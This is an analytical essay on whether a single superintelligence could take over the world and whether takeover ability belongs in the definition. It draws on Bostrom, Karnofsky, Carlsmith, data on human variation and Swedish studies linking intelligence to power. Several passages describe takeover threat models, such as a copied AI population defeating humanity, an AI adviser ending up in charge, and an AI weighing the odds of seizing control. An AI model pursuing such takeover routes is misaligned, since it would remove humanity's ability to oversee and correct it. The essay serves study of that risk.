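# Could a single superintelligence take over the world, and must it be able to in order to be one?

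## What are the two questions, and what do the terms mean?

A superintelligence is usually defined as a mind that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about superintelligent machines since at least the 1960s, and much of their writing concerns what one such machine could do to everyone else. Two questions recur in this literature, and people often answer one while believing they have answered the other. The first is whether a single AI, far more intelligent than any person, could take control of the world. The second is whether an AI must be able to do so to count as a superintelligence.

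The first question, about sufficiency, is whether superintelligence is enough to give a system the ability to take over the world. The second, about necessity, is whether a system must have that ability to be a superintelligence. A yes to either implies that if a system is a superintelligence, it can take over, but what would make this true differs between the two. We can answer the first by defining superintelligence in terms of thinking alone, then examining how much thinking can achieve in the world and against how much resistance. The answer to the second depends on what the word "superintelligence" means and what people need it for.

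Any grandmaster can beat a beginner, but that is not part of what "grandmaster" means, since the chess federation awards the title for a rating and tournament results. Similarly, someone can hold that every superintelligence could take over without making takeover part of the definition. Someone who does include it answers the sufficiency question yes by definition, but learns nothing about machines by doing so. It is still an open question whether a machine that outthinks every human being would qualify as a superintelligence under that definition.

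Conversely, a system might be able to take over without being a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argued that even "merely human-level" AI could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival human civilization in total population and resources. He compared this to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, competitive in size with our own, who try to bring civilization down using only the internet. No single member of that population has to be smarter than a smart human. Whether the whole population should count as one very intelligent mind depends on when many copies make one agent. If Karnofsky is right, proving that nobody has built a superintelligence would not rule out a takeover.

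### Intelligence and power

The sufficiency question is meaningful only if intelligence and power are different things, and the two are easy to confuse. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and history, recounted a conversation about this in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel granted the point. He had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

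It is more useful to keep "intelligence" for cognitive ability across many kinds of problem, and "power" for the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, even when others oppose them. Cognitive ability is much broader than skill at physics or mentally rotating shapes. One reader of Patel's essay objected that he had treated intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical, when power often depends on a wider set of abilities. The objection seems fair, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already included "general wisdom and social skills" alongside scientific creativity in his definition of superintelligence. By this definition, a superintelligence is a better persuader, judge of character and engineer than any human.

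The definition covers what a mind can work out and excludes everything it has, such as an office, money, allies, weapons, or people who will carry out its orders. Perhaps a sufficiently persuasive AI could acquire all of these. Whether it could, and against whom, is the sufficiency question, which should not be settled in advance by definition.

### Takeover, and being able against being willing

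A takeover happens when an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, gains control of the world that humans cannot reverse. An AI that runs a large company has not taken over, and neither has one that wins a war for a government that stays in charge afterwards. Control gained by any method counts. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which an AI serves as strategic adviser to one of them and somehow ends up in charge. He made the remark in an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's work, which Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

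An AI is takeover-capable if it could succeed at this in the world as it then stands. This depends on the AI's surroundings as well as on the AI itself, so the same system might be takeover-capable in one decade and not in another. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the same discussion, thought that a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared for one. But he would have been quite surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

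Being able to take over is also separate from wanting to. In an interview with Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed what an AI in a world of distributed power would have to weigh: what it stands to gain, how likely a given path to takeover is to succeed, and how good its alternative is. Only the likelihood of success concerns ability. An AI may be able to take over but never try because it is content with its alternative, or it may have every motive but no path that works. Both of the opening questions are about ability, so evidence that an AI is well-meaning doesn't answer either of them. Saying that an AI "could succeed" also leaves open how likely success is, and a system with one chance in a thousand is capable of takeover only in a very weak sense.

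Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Grace summarizes as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The word "sufficient" shows that the term describes an ability. Grace splits the question of whether one AI project will dictate the future into whether a project will attain such an advantage and whether it will then use it.

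Her readers applied the term to the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Joshua Fox suggested that it could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly built more. Another reader answered that the Soviet Union had lost much of its land, many of its troops and most of its industry in the German invasion of 1941 and 1942 and had still recovered, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The United States never tried, so it remains unclear whether its advantage would have been enough.

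Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the other term, singleton, as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which one party holds over the others, a singleton is a condition of the whole world, and it can come about without conquest. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a single moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton could also contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

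Bostrom's list also includes a friendly superintelligent machine, but only "assuming it was powerful enough" to be safe from every rival and to carry out its plans unhindered. He evidently did not think a machine had to be that powerful to count as superintelligent, since he added the power as a separate assumption.

It can be unclear whether several machines make up one agency. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to communicate so much faster than human committees that they could act as a single machine. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves, which he called a possible route to world government.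 He wanted only one machine in the end, under United Nations control.

### Three thresholds

Writers who disagree about superintelligence often have different levels of ability in mind. The lowest level predates the word "superintelligence". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which compares the machine with any one person. This definition did not guarantee that people could control the machine, so Good added the proviso that it be "docile".

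Bostrom's basic level is close to Good's. His 2014 book describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and the standard is again the best individual human. In his 1997 paper, Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. The 2014 book also distinguishes ways of being superintelligent, which *Superintelligence 5*, another of Grace's summaries, lists as speed, collective organization and quality of thought.

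The book then names a higher level, strong superintelligence, for intelligence vastly greater than that of present humanity combined. The gap between the two levels is large. A machine might be a better mathematician than any mathematician and a better general than any general, and still produce less in a year than eight billion people with their institutions and their division of labour. (The phrase has a rival use. A wiki entry on superintelligence edited by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala defines "strong superintelligence" by how the machine is designed, and not by how far its ability reaches.)

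The ability to take over makes a third level.

| Threshold | What it measures | What the system must exceed | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than any individual human | Cognition | The ablest person, in virtually every field | Good's ultraintelligent machine; Bostrom's superintelligence |
| Better than humanity combined | Cognition | The joint intellectual capacity of everyone alive | Bostrom's strong superintelligence |
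| Able to take over | Power | The resistance of the world as it then stands | Takeover-capable AI |

The table's bottom row, takeover, measures something different from the other two rows and has no fixed rank relative to them. Karnofsky's human-level population would be able to take over with no member above the first row. Grace described the opposite case, which involves the instances of an AI program. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. Even if all the instances together were far superior to the joint efforts of the rest of humanity, the AI could still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society may control different instances, which then do not act as a unit. She called this the usual outcome for new technologies.

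Some definitions of superintelligence demand more than Good's without requiring power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, requires a machine to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, or else optimal where nobody can do better. At tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence can only draw against a careful child. He adds that such a machine cannot obtain every outcome one can describe, but he expects that no human could improve on its plans. Let U measure how well an outcome serves the machine's goals, and let E[U|π] be the expected value of U if the machine follows plan π. If a person can find a plan π₁ with E[U|π₁] > E[U|π₀], that person should by default reject the claim that the machine would follow π₀.

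This standard is demanding, but it applies to a choice among the plans open to the machine. A superintelligence might run on a single computer with no network connection and one suspicious operator. By Yudkowsky's standard, it will choose a better plan for that situation than any human adviser could suggest. Whether any available plan would give it control of the world depends on its situation as well as its ability.

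People disagree about which threshold should define "superintelligence". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Participants in a 2026 forum discussion of his views, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, expect this to change the world faster than he does, and they could not agree on whether he believes in superintelligence.

### The argument from human variation

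One argument against automatic takeover starts from people. Human beings already differ a great deal in ability, and the cleverest of them are not in charge. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. People differ greatly in cognitive ability.
2. The ablest people do not rule the world.
3. So greater cognitive ability does not, by itself, bring domination.
4. What holds between more and less able people would also hold between people and an AI more able than any of them.
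5. So a single AI more able than any person would not automatically dominate the world.

Patel summed up the second premise as "The physicists are not running the world." People who make the argument in conversation tend to go straight from there to the conclusion about AI and leave out the fourth line. That line needs stating because the first three are only about humans. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "not automatically" denies only that superintelligence guarantees the ability to take over. Some superintelligences, or even most, could still have that ability given the right circumstances.

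Each line can be tested separately. Premise 1 depends on how widely people differ at a task, from the weakest performers to the strongest (the human range), and on what that range implies for machines. People on more than one side use this premise. Several participants in the *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* discussion took the large differences among human brains as a sign that the limits of intelligence lie far above us. Premise 2 depends on whether the most intelligent people fall short of being the most powerful, and on how strongly intelligence and power are correlated. Historical cases in which one abler agent, or a small group, overcame a whole society would cast doubt on the inference to line 3.

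Premise 4 extends the argument from people to machines, but an AI differs from a gifted person in ways that might undermine it. An AI can run as many copies, and it is unclear when those copies count as one agent. It may have routes to control that no individual human has had, but also limits that no human ruler has faced. It would also have to get far enough ahead of rival AIs, whereas a clever person among ordinary people has no comparable rivals. The argument doesn't address whether a superintelligence must be able to take over, because all five lines could be true whether or not the word "superintelligence" should imply that power.

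## How widely do humans differ in ability, and what follows for machines?

The argument from human variation starts from the premise that people differ greatly in cognitive ability, which most readers will probably accept. But a difference that looks enormous among people might be negligible among possible minds. If so, human history shows only the effects of small differences in intelligence, and we can infer little from it about a machine with a large lead.

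Yudkowsky made the best-known case that humans differ little in ability in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people usually picture a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to their right. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from theirs in design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

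The essay is mostly about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's. Many people, apparently including Yudkowsky, also took the diagram as a forecast that AI would pass Einstein soon after reaching the village idiot's level, because the two are close together. Bostrom's version was "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." But a machine might improve slowly through the human range and still have a long way to go above it. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, by which he meant the time AI would need to cover it. He did not withdraw his claim about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's.

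### What "wide" means

Chess gives the cleanest measure of performance. The Elo system rates players by their results, and if one player's rating is d points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game (a win counts 1 and a draw ½) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Magnus Carlsen holds the human record rating of 2882. By this formula, a beginner rated 800 could expect to take about one point from him in 160,000 games. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) cited estimates that the best possible chess machine would be rated around 3600, roughly 700 points above Carlsen, who would score about 1.5 percent against it. Vinding put an early beginner at around 300, so the distance from beginner to Carlsen is more than three times the distance from Carlsen to the best possible machine. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the distance above the best human is the larger of the two.

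This is only one game, as Vinding acknowledged, and a small closed game may have an unusually low ceiling. The ceiling is also uncertain, since the research group AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound on performance when it studied chess.

Output also varies widely in some kinds of work. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Programmers supposedly vary by a similar factor, though people dispute this. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All these people were good enough to work in a laboratory or enter the contest, so the range across everyone must be wider. However, AI Impacts warned that practice and non-cognitive skills might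 explain much of the gap. The opening post of *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* says that in many cognitive tasks, the median practitioner is closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that both sides had confused competence with the ability to learn. Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so his victory over someone who never plays is little evidence of how their brains differ. Barnett thought that people learn new things at fairly similar rates and differ far more in what they have already learned. A machine can need far more practice than a person to become equally competent. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed about a hundred million games to reach his level, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000.

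Comparing brains doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether we subtract or divide. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, compares species by encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Humans are further from chimpanzees than chimpanzees are from mice if we subtract these scores, but not if we divide them. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1050 to 1500 cubic centimetres, a gap not much smaller than the one between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's. Alexander offered this as a very weak proxy, since a brain can work badly without being small.

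The same ambiguity affects the one direct comparison of learning in the *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* discussion. Chimpanzees needed 1310 trials to learn a task, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The two gaps are similar in number of trials (550 and 622), but the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the chimpanzees needed only 1.7 times as many as the children. The figures come from a single 1960s psychology paper, and small children are not the bottom of the adult range.

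For forecasts about machines, the most useful measure is the effort it takes to build a machine at each level. Vinding noted that computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a chess novice to beating the world champion. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong post, estimates that going from three standard deviations below the human average IQ to three above, a span of about 90 points, corresponds to nearly a hundredfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms). That is a lot compared with how much people differ in height or weight, but AI developers have already achieved a hundredfold increase many times over.

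### Why similar brains might perform very differently

Yudkowsky's anatomical point doesn't explain why one brain would perform so much better than another of nearly the same design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, answered that the smartest people may be better copies of that design. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A broken car already contains nearly all the design work, so a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. An inventor whose first car also goes at two miles per hour might need two centuries to build a rocket car. Similarity of design is therefore little guide to how hard it is to get from the slow car's speed to the fast one's. As an extreme case, Grace noted that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI passed the dead human's level long ago without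 soon surpassing living humans.

Genetics supplies a reason to expect many slightly broken cars. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes some of the old ones. In a simple model, each person gains U new harmful mutations per generation, and selection removes a fraction s of the existing stock. The stock stops growing when gains equal losses, so the average person carries

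n* = U/s

harmful mutations. Suppose each mutation lowers ability by an amount a, and people carry them independently at random. The number carried then has a standard deviation of about √(U/s), and ability has a standard deviation of about a√(U/s).

This expression doesn't include how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would differ in ability whether improving on the human design were easy or impossible. AI Impacts therefore concluded that we can't infer much about machines from human variation alone. Grace allowed one exception, which concerns a. If the harm from a single mutation is closely related to the difficulty of a single design improvement, then the spread in human ability is some evidence of how hard it is to build something smarter.

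I think the argument is right as far as it goes, though it explains less than it might seem to.

Alexander objected that, whatever causes people to differ in ability, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. Beren (2025) raised a different problem in *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically*. Faults that impair the whole brain, such as less efficient neurons, should make people worse at everything, but some people are brilliant in many fields and hopeless at mathematics. This counts against general damage as a full explanation. Mutations that damage particular parts of the brain could still produce uneven talents, much as breaking a random part in each of a hundred identical machines would give them different faults.

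On the mutation account, if everyone carries some harmful mutations, a person with none might outperform anyone who has ever lived. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. He admitted that this sounds absurd. The calculation requires the effects of genes to keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has observed them doing so.

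### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts also measured the human range by how long machines took to cross it. Its case studies, mostly from October 2020, are now dated, but they are still the most systematic attempt at this among the works discussed here.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
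| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease from images | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained human, 2012 | Trained human, 2015 | 3 |

These dates are less certain than they look. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its start date from a published graph with no stated source. Its end date is 2006 rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, when Go programs rarely played in tournaments. The figure for draughts is a one-line result from AI Impacts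 (2020).

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, pointed out that the machine compares less favourably with people if the rules bar it from giving commands faster than a person can. The eye-disease result, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, covers only a small part of the human range, at the top, and AI took a decade to cross that part alone.

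ImageNet is the exception, and its human baseline rests on very few people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task with no time limit and got between 74 and 89 percent right. The upper benchmark came from the better of two trained annotators, who made errors on 5.1 percent of the images. Few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do it after years of training.

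These cases are good evidence against a sudden leap from beginner to champion, at least in games, but weaker evidence about minds in general. Alexander suggested that the range of human chess ability may look wide because our brains did not evolve for chess, so a bad player uses very little of the brain's capacity. He compared this to a child with a powerful computer that can run only Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. He gave driving as a counterexample, since it ought to suit our brains well, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

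Years are also an odd measure of a gap in ability, because the time AI takes to cross it depends on how much money, computing power and talent people put in. AI Impacts conceded that past rates of progress would be less informative if future progress came about in a substantially different way, for example through AI systems that improve themselves.

### Recent contests

Progress in mathematics has been faster. As late as December 2024, many people said that language models were fundamentally incapable of reasoning. In 2025, two systems built on such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky thinks that AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models, and he has described the stretch that surprised him as less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Anyone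 who expected AI to cross the range of human ability in weeks would find that very slow, though it is much faster than the progress in chess.

But the Olympiad doesn't give a crossing time comparable to those in the table. Its contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so it has no beginner level to measure from. This problem is common, and the project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* ran into it too. The project planned to measure how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the best, but largely changed its approach, partly because people had tested some programs only against experts. A gold medal also doesn't mark the top of the human range, since professional mathematicians work on problems that take months or years.

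Some well-known tests have no natural human range. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions at graduate level or beyond. Its creators first tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). A low score at release therefore reflected how they chose the questions, and a rising score since then doesn't show a machine moving from the village idiot towards Einstein.

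There may also be no single point at which machines cross the human range. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post from May 2025, gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write Python code and dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. No human has that combination of abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from 2026, criticises the assumption that we can rank humans and machines along one line. If their abilities are mixed so differently, a machine can be above the human range in one task and below it in another for years. Its average may then fall within the human range even though the machine resembles no person. A single line could still describe the broad trend if machines went from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a few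 years.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

In the 2026 LessWrong thread on Dario Amodei, one participant took an optimistic view of human variation. Human minds already differ so much under tight physical limits that the participant expected extra intelligence to keep bringing gains well beyond the human level. A human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, much of which goes on things other than thought. A machine in a datacentre has no such limits on its size or energy.

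This inference works only if the differences among people are evidence about whether better minds can be built. If those differences come mostly from damage, they show how far a brain can fall below its design, and we need separate evidence that better designs exist. Alexander found some in evolution. Suppose the human range is vast, so that on an imaginary scale a chimpanzee scores 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI would then take a long time to cross it. But evolution produced that whole range from something like a chimpanzee in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but then easy to enlarge. The AI progress he knew of in 2017 didn't fit this pattern, because building a better chess engine still took a lot of work.

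How far machines can surpass humans also depends on how much more input each gain requires. The LessWrong contributor estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 45 IQ points. At that rate, a machine with an IQ of 200 would need around 170 times the compute of one at 100, which is feasible. An IQ of 3000 would need about 10^64 times as much, which the contributor suspects is physically impossible, even for a civilization that used its star's entire energy output. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold that far outside the human range, or whether IQ means anything there. Still, the example shows that evidence for minds well above Einstein's doesn't necessarily rule out a practical limit on intelligence.

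Finally, the extra intelligence has to be useful. Amodei doubts that it always is, since much of the work in biology is running experiments and getting medicines through regulators. A tenfold difference between two scientists in the same laboratory is some evidence that ability matters, but it doesn't show how much ability could achieve without a laboratory.

Sceptics about takeover stress that society already copes with the same variation among humans. Some people are ten times as productive as their colleagues, yet they have not taken control of the world. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, offers chess as a reason for calm. Engines have outplayed the best humans for decades, and a phone can now play at grandmaster level. Vinding argued against a sudden takeoff by one machine, citing the wide range of human ability and the long cultural history behind human technology.

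This inference works only if the human range is wide compared with the machine's lead. If Yudkowsky's diagram is right about how much room there is above Einstein, society has dealt only with differences in ability that are tiny compared with that lead. The chess evidence helps the sceptic, since it suggests that the best humans are fairly close to the ceiling in at least one domain. But nobody has comparable evidence for persuasion, strategy or engineering, which seem much more relevant to takeover.

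The sceptic's argument also requires the ability gaps that society has already absorbed to be similar in kind to the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Exceptional people usually excel at only a few things, and a chess engine can only play chess. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be far ahead of humans in virtually every field at once, and no society has ever had a member like that.

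## Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

The second premise of the argument from human variation is that the most intelligent people do not rule the world. This is hard to dispute if we mean physicists. But a trait can help people gain power even if the most powerful people don't have an unusual amount of it. So we need to know how strongly intelligence and power are correlated, and why the correlation isn't stronger.

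Patel, whose May 2026 essay contains the remark about physicists, thinks many people misunderstand how anyone becomes powerful. He blames games such as Go and Diplomacy (a board game of alliances and betrayals in Europe before the First World War), which reward strategic reasoning and little else. In both games, the pieces go wherever the player sends them, whereas real presidents and generals need other people to obey. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. On this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. When he leaves office, most of that authority will pass to his successor, regardless of how intelligent the successor is.

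Patel also points out that AI systems are currently getting smarter because developers train them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks is only weakly connected with power. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. His point therefore applies to the systems companies are building now and implies little about a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

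### Clever people and clever countries

In his other main argument, Patel compares individuals with nations. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. He attributes the difference to spillovers, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more, and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build a global empire.

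A small formula shows how both correlations can be true. Suppose a person's income y depends on their own ability x, on the average ability m in their country, and on luck e:

y = a·x + b·m + e.

Everyone in a country shares the same average ability, *m*, so someone who is one unit abler than a neighbour can expect to out-earn them by only *a*. If two countries' averages differ by one unit, the expected gap between their average incomes is *a* + *b*, where *b* is the spillover.

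However, luck mostly averages out over millions of people, so national averages would correlate strongly even if b were zero. Some of the correlation probably also arises because rich countries can afford better schools and nutrition, which may raise test scores. The national correlation is therefore weaker evidence for spillovers than Patel's essay suggests, though cases like Trevithick's show that an inventor's work can benefit many other people.

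Patel concludes that the likely winners are automated firms, which will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI that outthinks everyone. AI would still win, which isn't obviously good for humans. One reader of Patel's essay replied that it shouldn't reassure anyone, because AIs can communicate with each other far more easily than with people. But competing firms are not acting together, so their success would not be a takeover unless they started to coordinate.

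### Earners, executives and politicians

Sweden is a good place to test how closely intelligence and power go together, because for decades its military tested nearly every man in the country at about age 18, and several research teams have matched the results to the men's later careers. Conscripts took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Psychologists interviewed them to judge traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Both scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5, and each step is half a standard deviation.

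In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found a strong overall relationship between cognitive ability and wages among 59,000 men. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. In its announcement of the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested that luck and social background probably play a major role.

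The plateau may be specific to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) ran a similar analysis on Finnish men, whom the army tests in much the same way. His main comparison used the average earnings from age 35 to 45 of men born between 1962 and 1974. The two countries' curves look very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, the Swedish curve flattens and the Finnish one gets steeper. The Finnish data cap the very highest wages, but this should make the curve look flatter than it is, so the cap can't explain the steepness.

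Terviö marked his note "very preliminary" and could not explain the difference. The two countries may distinguish earnings from capital income differently, or Sweden's future top earners may have taken the test less seriously. Until someone explains the difference, the plateau is weak evidence that ability stops mattering near the top. Even in Finland, though, men in the top 1 percent of earnings scored, on average, only at about the 80th percentile in cognitive ability.

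A surgeon may earn a lot but command very few people, so chief executives are a better test of power than high earners. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) uses scores for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 148 ran a large one, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median chief executive in this group scored higher than 83 percent of the population in cognitive ability and 92 percent in the interview, and was taller than 74 percent.

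The table below compares these 148 men with doctors. Each figure shows how many standard deviations the group's average is above the population average, calculated from the averages that Adams and colleagues report.

| Trait | Chief executives of large firms | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Interview score | 1.30 | 0.74 |
| Cognitive score | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| Verbal part of the cognitive test | 1.09 | 1.19 |
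| Spatial part of the cognitive test | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Height | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Patel had guessed that extreme power might correlate even less with the ability to "manipulate abstract concepts and rotate shapes" than with height. These executives stand out more for their overall cognitive test scores than for their height, so the guess is wrong about them if it covers cognitive ability as a whole. It is closer to right about rotating shapes, because their lead on the spatial part of the test is about the same as their lead in height. But running a large Swedish company is very different from the kind of power Patel had in mind.

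Many men who never got near the top had similar scores. More than 60,000 men in the sample had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-firm chief executive. Among chief executives, the traits accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in firm size. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits appear to be necessary for reaching the top, but not sufficient.

Politicians are closer to Patel's own examples. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the military's cognitive scores to men who stood in Swedish elections between 1991 and 2010. The average man scored 5.1. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7, which puts members of parliament about 0.84 standard deviations above the population. Family background explains only a small part of this, since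 the gap between elected politicians and their own siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

Members of parliament nonetheless scored below doctors, lawyers and academic economists. The economists did badly on the leadership score, which comes from the psychologist's interview. Ability did not follow power exactly within politics either, since Swedes often regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet mayors had the lower average. So the most intelligent Swedes are probably not the ones running the country, but the people who run it are clearly cleverer than average.

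These scores tell us little about the most able people. Everyone in the top 4 percent gets a 9, and Wai (2014) notes that a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent. Adams and colleagues split the top cognitive band into four groups, each about 1 percent of the population, and found that chief executives' pay kept rising roughly in a straight line across these groups. Very high intelligence therefore doesn't seem to be a handicap, at least in business. But even the highest of these groups doesn't separate people who are one in a million from people who are one in a hundred.

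### A toy model

It may seem odd that intelligence could help people gain power when so few of the most intelligent people are powerful. A toy model shows why it isn't. Suppose we could measure everyone's intelligence x and power y in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the average of one rises in a straight line with the other. If their correlation is r, then

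E[y | x] = r·x and E[x | y] = r·y.

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3. About one person in 30,000 reaches 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. We should expect someone at that level to be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average in power, which is only about the top 12 percent.

The most powerful of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in power. We should expect this person to be 0.3 × 6.3 = 1.9 standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 128. Around 230 million people would be more intelligent.

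In this imaginary world, high intelligence still greatly improves a person's chance of supreme power, but that chance remains extremely small. Among people of equal intelligence, power varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.95. The person 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence has roughly one chance in 25 million of reaching the level of the world's most powerful person. That is more than two thousand times the chance for someone of average intelligence, which is roughly one in 55 billion.

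The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but it's not far from what the data on Swedish executives suggest. Suppose we treat the 148 heads of large firms as the 148 most powerful men among the 1.3 million. In the model, their average power would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Their average cognitive score was 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a correlation of about 1.04 / 3.9, or 0.27. This estimate is crude because it ignores ministers, judges and rich owners. Even if the correlation were 0.5, we should expect the most powerful person to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and some six million people would still be more intelligent.

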